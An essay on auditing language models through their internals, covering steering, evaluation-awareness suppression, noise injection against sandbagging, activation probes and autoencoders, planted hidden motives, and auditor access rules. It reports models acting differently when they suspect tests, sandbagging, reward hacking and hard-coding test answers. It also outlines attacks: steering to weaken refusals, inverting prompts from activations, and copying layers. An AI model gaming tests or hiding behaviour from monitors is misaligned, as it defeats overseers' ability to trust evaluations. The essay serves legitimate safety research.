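According to a notice on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company had deprecated Ember by February 2026, so attackers can no longer target it. Goodfire gives no reason in the notice. It now promotes Silico, a platform for building and correcting models.

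The attack gave the researchers little that they couldn't have had anyway. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and steer it at home, and Goodfire published its feature dictionaries for both models. What a hosted service adds to the danger depends on whether the weights are already public and on which directions the customer can use:

| Access | What an attacker can do | What the provider can still do |
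|---|---|---|
| A menu of labelled features | Try features until one weakens refusals | Remove features, limit the strength, block replies, close the account |
| Any direction the customer supplies | Try random directions, or calculate one on a downloaded copy if the weights are public | Limit the strength, block replies, close the account |
| The weights | Find the refusal direction, erase it permanently and run the model without filters | Nothing once the attacker has a copy |

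Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a research site where signed-in users can enter their own directions for selected models, which is the middle kind of access. Offering this on a closed model would be much riskier than Ember was, because users could try random directions without knowing anything about the model's internals. Anthropic was more cautious when it invited developers to apply for a test version of a steering API for Claude. It offered only some features and banned their use in finished products.

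### Suppressing signs of test awareness

A safety test is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher writing as peralice describes placing Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a recognisable test could make Fable 5.2 seem several times more honest than it is.

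Auditors with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its internal signs of test awareness, which is useful because they can't easily make every test look real. They find a direction in the activations by contrasting texts about tests with texts about ordinary use, then steer the model away from the test side and repeat the safety tests.

Anthropic subtracted a test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before it released the model in September 2025. This was part of the assessment in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report published with the model. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers had found that the model was becoming increasingly aware of evaluations. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% in the ordinary test to 8% after the subtraction.

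The company repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card, which reports "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour. The model became more willing to follow harmful instructions from the business deploying it and to help users with misuse, but results on other tests changed little.

Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than the ordinary tests suggest. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case it would be suspicious of real criminals too, and steering removed a defence that works in practice. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way is to look for the same internal signs of suspicion when real users ask for harmful help. If they appear as often as in tests, the second explanation becomes more likely.

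According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test, but had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. The tests may therefore have understated how differently the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

Claude Mythos Preview's system card, which Anthropic published in April 2026, has a section on the same intervention. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds thinner evidence in the company's newest card. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse. The steering experiments were an attempt to measure this effect.

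### Does a steered model still resemble the deployed one?

The main objection to these experiments is that nobody deploys the steered model. If it misbehaves, the steering may have revealed how the original model behaves when it isn't being observed, or it may have caused the misbehaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions, with no connection to test awareness, raised harmful answers from 0% to 4.6%. Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 8% is not much larger. The models, behaviours and steering strengths differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why an auditor has to repeat the test with random directions of the same strength. Only the part of a rise that exceeds the random result is evidence about test awareness.

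Directions from unrelated contrasts, such as formal and casual writing, would be a stricter control than random directions. The model uses them to process text, so they may disturb it more. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the rate of harmful answers was 1 to 4 points higher with dictionary features than with random directions. Gentic.news reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute included control directions from other contrasts when it repeated the Opus 4.6 procedure.

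Steering can also damage a model in ways that automatic scoring misses. Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Most of the facts were right at moderate strength, but all of them were wrong at the highest strength. An AI judge still gave the highest-strength reply a high score because it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. An auditor therefore has to check that a steered model keeps its ordinary abilities.

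A model may also detect the steering. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that an auditor then can't tell whether the model changed its behaviour because of the steering direction or because it detected the interference. A model that detects interference might well conclude that it is being tested.

The best reply to the objection is an experiment in which the researchers knew how the model behaved when deployed. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than when deployed. They first trained it on documents describing this behavior, then on examples of it. When they steered the model away from test awareness, it wrote code in tests as it did when deployed.

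Hua et al. calculated the steering direction from the original model, before it had learned the habit. This is useful because an auditor may not trust the final model's activations. A developer could keep an early version of each model for this purpose.

The experiment shows that the method can work, but type hints are harmless and the researchers created the habit themselves. A model that learned to behave better in tests during its main training might represent its awareness of being tested in a more complicated way. The effect of steering on safety behaviour also differed between models when *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness.

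A rise in bad behaviour after steering is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves when it isn't being tested. If behaviour doesn't change, that is reassuring only if the auditor can show that steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Steering apparently didn't fully suppress that awareness in Opus 4.6.

### Random noise as a test for hidden ability

Auditors can also expose a model that is deliberately underperforming by adding small random numbers to its weights and running an ordinary benchmark, as *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes. This is simpler than fine-tuning on correct answers, which also works but requires somebody to supply the answers. Adding noise isn't strictly steering, because it changes weights instead of activations, but it relies on a similar weakness.

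Noise normally makes a model slightly worse. But if the model is holding back, a little noise may disrupt that behavior before it damages the underlying ability, and the score goes up. Random steering may break refusals for a similar reason, since a refusal also stops a model from doing something it can do.

The researchers told several models to underperform and tried many levels of noise, with five random samples at each. Scores rose consistently at some levels. To guard against mistaking luck for hidden ability, they compared each result with the largest improvement that noise had produced in the same model when it was not underperforming. The share of single noisy trials that beat this benchmark ranged from 61% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 100% for a fine-tuned Mistral model.

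Noise also raised the scores of two password-locked models. It never helped when the prompt included the password and the models were already performing at full strength, so it is unlikely that the noise was simply improving the models.

The main practical difficulty is that the auditor has to search for a noise level each time, because no single level worked for every model and test. With 100 levels and five samples at each, the auditor runs the benchmark 500 times. The auditor also needs the weights, or a provider willing to add the noise. The highest score they find is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

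## What does reading a model's activations reveal?

Reading a model's activations without changing them does not affect its behaviour, but may reveal information that its replies don't show. An auditor might find a hidden tendency, or signs that the model has classified the conversation as a likely test without mentioning it. An attacker might find another user's text or details of the model's design.

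### Three ways to read activations

A model's activations at one token are thousands of unlabelled numbers, so an auditor needs a tool to interpret them. The simplest is a probe. The auditor collects texts that have some property and texts that don't, records the activations for each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Suppose a probe for harmful intent multiplies two activations by 2 and −1, adds the results, and subtracts 2. A text with the activations (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, and a text with (1, 2) scores −2. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts these scores to 73% and 12% probabilities of harmful intent.

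A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so an auditor can't use one to find a flaw nobody has thought of. Like a steering direction, it also picks up any accidental difference between the two groups of texts used to train it.

Sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries that Goodfire used for steering, don't require choosing in advance what to look for. Training penalises errors in rebuilding the activations and, in a common version, the total strength of the directions used. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a text might produce the activations (3, 4). The first two directions can rebuild these activations with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third direction alone can rebuild them with a strength of 5, so training favours it.

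Real dictionaries have thousands of directions, and many are active on almost any text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore give more weight to directions that are rarely active. They multiply each direction's average strength in the text by the natural logarithm of one over the fraction of all tokens on which it is active, and rank the directions by the result. The logarithm is 0.7 for a direction that is active on half of all tokens and 9.2 for one that is active on one token in 10,000.

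The logit lens is a quicker method that needs no training. It applies the output weights to a middle layer's activations, as if that layer were the last. In the "cat sat on the" example, middle-layer activations of (0, −1) would make "roof" the top token, although the model's final output is "mat". An auditor can therefore see words that the model represents partway through but does not output.

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder can be trained without such examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives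 the activations at one token and writes a description. The second predicts the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the prediction accurate.

That reward doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions that still scored well. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. On their scale, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a description leaves out a good deal, and an auditor can't conclude that a thought was absent just because the description doesn't mention it.

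### How far can an auditor trust the descriptions?

One early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An auditor probably wouldn't have known which probe to train to discover this.

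The descriptions also suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases when Claude was tested for destructive actions during coding, although Claude never voiced it. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

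Nobody knows what the model really suspected, so the researchers couldn't check these rates directly. Instead, they checked that the rates moved as expected. The rates rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the rates or left them unchanged. The rates are therefore useful for comparing tests, but 26% doesn't mean the model was suspicious exactly 26% of the time. In a blackmail test, the tool found less suspicion than the model stated, apparently because the researchers read only 50 tokens of each long reply.

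The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. An auditor can catch an invented king by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is almost certainly wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was computing something about dogs.

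Steering can partly check whether a description of a model's activations is accurate. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model by the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had identified a plan the model was using. An auditor who can only read activations can't run this check.

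### Hunting for a planted motive

To measure whether these tools help, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see which auditors can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had learned about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditors had to find out why the model did such things.

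*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded. The teams had different kinds of access, so we can learn little from this result about activations alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes on this task depended heavily on access to the training data. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could succeed with a feature dictionary trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. The first dictionary may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

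Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools on general text only and gave some agents no access to the model's training data. Agents that could read descriptions of the activations found the motive in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without the descriptions found it less than 3% of the time, even with a feature dictionary. The dictionary revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

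This is the clearest advantage for activation access in any of these experiments, but the success rate is still low. If audits were independent, an auditor would need about 20 of them for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, and would then have to recognise it among the wrong ones. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a tool trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included some of the habits but never reward models. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often found the fictional study almost at once, so the descriptions added nothing.

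### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an instruction written in code, and one assumed the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without help from a tool.

The best methods used only text. In one, the auditor wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the auditor had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where the training to keep the secret seemed to have less effect. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Almost no method revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, although asking in another language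 helped.

Reading activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, but by less. Reading them worked better when the model was answering an ordinary question that required the secret than when it was refusing to reveal the secret. A model can refuse without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. An auditor should therefore read the activations while the model is answering a question that requires the secret.

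The researchers also found that such an experiment can easily make the tools look better than they are. In a first draft, they trained two kinds of model on little besides the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations and made reading the activations look unrealistically effective. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

### A larger comparison

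*AuditBench* is the broadest test so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then gave each model either weaker or stronger training against disclosing its behaviour, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

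With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The three best tools used only text and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. The openings could be the start of a reply, the start of a user's message or plain text outside any conversation. The plain text openings did best overall.

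| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average with five activation tools | Best text tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 34%, the same as chat alone | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

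The averages for activation tools slightly understate how much reading activations helps, because two of the five tools steered the model instead. One of those two, which steered towards honesty, made models admit to faults they didn't have and cut the agent's overall success to 22.3%. The other four tools averaged about three points above chat alone across all 56 models. Activation oracles were among the best of them, while feature dictionaries and the logit lens helped little. The losses in the table are also weak evidence that activation tools hurt the agent's performance, because it made only 224 attempts with chat alone in each row, and luck could easily shift its score by three points.

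The text tool's highest scores also need some caution, because a model that learned its behaviour from documents may just write similar documents when it continues plain text. Nobody knows whether an accidental flaw would appear as readily. No tool of either kind helped much on the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

Activations did help the agent find some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In the version with documents and weaker training, the agent found this in one of 16 investigations with chat alone, eight with a feature dictionary and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the text tools, it found the behaviour in 15. Another model praised Anthropic's researchers, and no activation tool helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it found the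 behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with weaker training, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have done better with the same features.

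### Why text methods may lose their lead

In two of these three sets of experiments, an auditor with the right text tools did better than one who read activations. But to use those tools, the auditor has to write the start of the model's reply or remove the markers that separate user from model, and many commercial services don't allow either. An auditor with a less restrictive text interface could get some of the same results without access to activations.

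Planted secrets also suit text methods, because each has a short answer that the model can reveal. An unspoken suspicion of being tested is harder to detect this way. If an auditor asks about it afterwards, the model may answer dishonestly or work out the answer only when asked.

Text methods also depend on models putting their reasoning into words, which they may do less in future. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

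The team has largely turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The experiments support that caution, since a tool that finds a planted motive in one out of seven audits would miss far too much by itself.

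The computation required also limits what a monitor can do. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every token it examines, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Probes need so little computation that they can run constantly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer in monitoring the company's internal use of its models, followed by a reviewing model and then an investigating agent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Goodfire reports a clear signal in the activations, though the company sells interpretability tools.

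### Recovering a user's text

For an attacker, the most direct use of activations is to recover the prompt somebody typed. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activations in models with a standard architecture.

The researchers consider how the distance between the activations for two prompts changes as the model's weights vary. This distance is a very smooth function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on an infinitely thin set, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. For any two prompts, the researchers can construct weights that produce different activations, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in the thin set, and the researchers show that ordinary training doesn't move them into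 it.

The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. A model that stores 4,096 activations with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits at the last token, and each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible sets of activations, so some prompts must produce the same set. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same activations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes language models as invertible over real text but not over arbitrary numerical inputs.

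An attacker who has the weights and one layer's activations at every position can recover the prompt fairly easily. The activations at the first token depend only on that token, so the attacker tries candidates until one produces a match, then keeps that token and does the same for the next. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 640,000 attempts, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take about 10^90.

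Nikolaou and colleagues use the model's gradients to choose better candidates for each token. On GPT-2 Small, they recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds each on average. On compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. This took about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama. They have no efficient method for recovering a prompt from the last token's activations alone, although in principle those activations identify the whole prompt.

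All these models are small and open, so the researchers could test candidates on their own copies. The same attack would work against a company that hosts an open model and leaks its stored activations. Against a closed model, the attacker would have no weights or gradients, but could test each candidate by sending it as a request if the provider returned activations for any prompt. Testing candidates in random order would take tens of thousands of requests per token. A language model could suggest likely words to try first, as Thomas and colleagues showed in 2025 using activations from a model they could run. Nobody in these studies tried the attack on a commercial service.

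The attacker also needs activations from somebody else's text. Customers who see activations only for their own prompts already know what those prompts say, but the activations could expose a hidden system message that came before them. A larger risk is that a provider stores activations, for monitoring or to save computation, and treats them as anonymous data. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should have the same legal protection as the text itself.

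### Learning a model's design and copying it

Raw activations immediately reveal part of a model's design. The length of the activation list is the model's width, which researchers in 2024 had to work out from thousands of logprobs. If the provider returns every layer, the attacker can count them. A common rule of thumb is that a model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. For Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives 64 billion, close to the actual 70 billion. The rule fails for models that divide their layers into many "experts" and use only a few at a time, as many leading models do.

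Access to activations would also make the weights easier to copy. The 2024 attack recovered the output layer only in unknown coordinates, because the attackers saw the logits but not the activations that produced them. Someone who sees both can solve for that layer's weights. In the earlier example, text B had the activations (1, 0) and gave "mat" a logit of 1, so the first weight for "mat" is 1. Text A had (2, 1) and a logit of 3, so the second weight is also 1. Doing this for a model with a width of 4,096 would require 4,096 suitable texts.

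Earlier layers are harder to copy because they aren't simple sums. But an attacker who sees the activations entering and leaving a layer could train a copy of that layer by itself, which should be easier than imitating the whole model from its replies. Developers have long used activations in a similar way to train smaller versions of their own networks. It is unknown whether this would save much on a frontier model. The attacker would need activations for an enormous amount of text, and a provider could notice or limit requests on that scale.

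### Why reading alone can't remove refusals

Reading a model's activations changes neither the activations nor the weights, so it doesn't affect how often the model refuses harmful requests. To suppress refusals, an attacker has to steer the model, retrain it or find a better prompt.

Reading activations can help with the last of these. As with logprobs, an attacker can measure whether a new version of a prompt is closer to working, even if the model still refuses. Activations may be more informative than logprobs, because Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. An attacker who reads both could tell whether a prompt has disguised the request or only weakened the refusal. The attacker could also look for prompts that a provider's probes would miss, but would have to guess how those probes work.

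As with fine-tuning and steering, the danger would come mainly from closed models more capable than any open one, and it would also depend on how much the provider returned. An attacker learns far less from a single probe score than from 4,096 activations at every layer, but even one score can guide a search if it is precise enough and the attacker can request it repeatedly.

### Research services that host open models

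The largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need more hardware than most university groups have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, runs these models for researchers. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight software library, which sends the instructions to NDIF's servers. The servers carry them out while the model runs and return the values the researcher asked to save. These can be activations from any layer, or only a result calculated from them, such as a probe's score.

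Researchers can also change activations during their own runs. Several can share one copy of a model because a change made for one experiment doesn't affect the others. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) warns that this kind of openness could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. But the service hosts open-weight models, so it mainly saves an attacker the cost of the computers.

Neuronpedia's newsletter (2026) announces a simpler service that lets visitors read descriptions of activations in a browser. Anthropic supplied natural language autoencoders for several open models and the code to train more.

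Neither service offers a closed frontier model. OpenAI's public API doesn't return activations. Mitiga, a security company, asked AI labs to expose their models' internal states to customers, but its *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reports that they had not responded. So outside researchers can test Anthropic's method on open models but can't repeat its measurements of how often Claude suspects a test.

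## What access do auditors get, and how can it be made safe?

Auditors invited to test a company's model often get more access than the public API offers, but they rarely get access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues studied published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models, and sorted what auditors could be given into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

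| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text in and out before release; written reasoning; a version without refusal training; safety filters the auditor can switch off | Logprobs; sampling settings; fine-tuning on any data; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; the safety measures and how well they perform | Details of tools and settings; how the company ran its own tests | Contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
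| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the audit |

The levels usefully separate fine-tuning on an auditor's own data, which needs AL2, from fine-tuning where the auditor also chooses the loss function, which needs AL3. They handle activations less well. Charnock and colleagues class limited reading of activations as grey-box access but leave it out of their list for AL2. Read literally, this means an auditor who only wanted to run a probe would have to ask for AL3, which also includes gradients and detailed information about the training data.

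The labels are also no longer used consistently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt AL1 to AL3 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, and urge everyone to agree on common terms. But they put a model's raw written reasoning in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. A company that promises "AL1 access" may therefore or may not be offering that reasoning.

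### What European rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the AI Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models more specific. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it. The access must be "appropriate", and the Code gives three standards for judging that. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods.

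The match is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and it is most convincing for AL1. After a model's release, signatories have to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures, along with its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that providing the same access before release would cost about as much and be about as risky, so signatories should probably provide it then too.

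The case for AL2 is weaker. Charnock and colleagues call it the state of the art because companies have provided its main elements before. But logprobs and fine-tuning were largely products OpenAI sold to ordinary customers, and it has since withdrawn logprobs from its top models and begun to close its fine-tuning service. If the standard depends on what companies have recently offered, they can lower it by offering less. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, recommends that developers let evaluators fine-tune a model if users can. This has a similar weakness, because the recommendation no longer applies once a developer stops selling fine-tuning.

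A signatory can't rely on the levels as a safe harbour. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply with the Code. Hurel and colleagues read the Code as including access to a model's internal components where appropriate, which would make some AL3 access an ordinary requirement for certain audits.

The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

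Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a separate power to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use it when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or when investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Google objected to the source code example in 2021, but for a language model "other technical means" may matter more, because it could cover logprobs or activations. Academics and private auditors can't invoke Article 92 unless the Commission appoints them.

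### What evaluators received

Two months after the Code came out, Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The evaluators were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. They had about a quarter of the time the Code treats as normal, though this doesn't prove a breach because the Code allows exceptions. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with so little time can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

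The short period was a particular problem for Sonnet 4.5, since Apollo worried that the model's deception rates were low partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers could investigate this by steering the model's activations, but an outsider would have needed AL3 access to do the same.

Evaluators sometimes have to trust a developer's statements about information they can't see. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance is useful if honest, but METR couldn't check it. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

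One striking recent result needed only part of AL1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't describe the models as released to the public.

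A success like this is easy to interpret without deeper access, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because fine-tuning might have brought out skill that the testers' prompts missed. The jump from no successes to success in every completed run is also the kind of change for which Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 or AL3.

Some outsiders have had AL2 access to closed models. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 in a test arranged with OpenAI, and a year later Carlini and colleagues used logprobs from OpenAI's models with the company's permission. Both teams were studying attacks rather than auditing a model for release. Two official evaluators, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters. The companies gave them the filters' scores, design details and a list of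 known weaknesses.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access, which includes access to activations, on a closed model. The evidence that such access improves audits therefore comes from open models and from developers' own staff.

### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that auditors could help someone copy a model. The 2024 attacks showed that logprobs can reveal a model's width, and activations and gradients could reveal more. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can let auditors run experiments on its own servers, so that the weights never leave. Some risk remains, but the known attacks on commercial models recovered only the output layer and needed a very large number of requests, which a developer watching a handful of named auditors should notice.

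In 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But auditors at any of the three levels can work without downloading the model.

Knowledge is harder to contain than files because no technical control can make a person forget it. An auditor who learns how to get past a model's filters could reveal the method, and one who works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, which discourage disclosure, and giving each auditor only the information their task requires.

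Audits also take staff time and can delay a release. A company has to prepare access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a launch. It may keep changing the model during the audit, so after 20 business days the auditor may have tested a version that nobody will deploy. Charnock and colleagues propose a single contact person and standard terms, which would save negotiating each audit from scratch.

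Deeper access can save auditors some time. Logprobs partly make up for a short testing period, and they could show with little effort whether the final model differs from the one the auditor tested. But three days of activation access may be no more useful to an auditor than three days of text-only access, because examining a model's internals takes time to set up.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer AL2 now. That seems right for logprobs and fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered to thousands of strangers for years with far less supervision than an audit would have. It is less clear that developers could safely share the safety filters' responses, which would show an attacker exactly how close a request came to passing.

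### How risky is each kind of access?

Hurel and colleagues try to connect each kind of access with the harm it could cause, using an access–risk matrix that rates how much an attacker would gain from obtaining an evaluator's access. The table below shows the three most relevant rows as columns, which cover querying a model, reading its internals and changing them.

| Risk | Query: text, reasoning and logits | Read: activations, weights and architecture | Write: activations, weights and safety controls |
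|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of its design | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model as a weapon | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
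| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | Not rated | High |

"High" means the access is a main route to the harm, and an attacker would find it much harder to cause the harm without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

The ratings are also expert judgements rather than measurements. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The paper draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and on published research and reported incidents. Google supported the project, though the paper does not necessarily represent its views. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want others to revise them as evidence accumulates. The paper includes published examples of each risk, but few involve an evaluator.

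The broad categories make some kinds of access look more dangerous than they are. Reading internals gets a high rating for theft mainly because someone who can read the weights can copy them. An auditor who sees activations through an interface can't do that, and one who sees only a probe's score learns much less. A company that refused to return probe scores because of this rating would be applying a judgement about weights to a much more limited kind of access.

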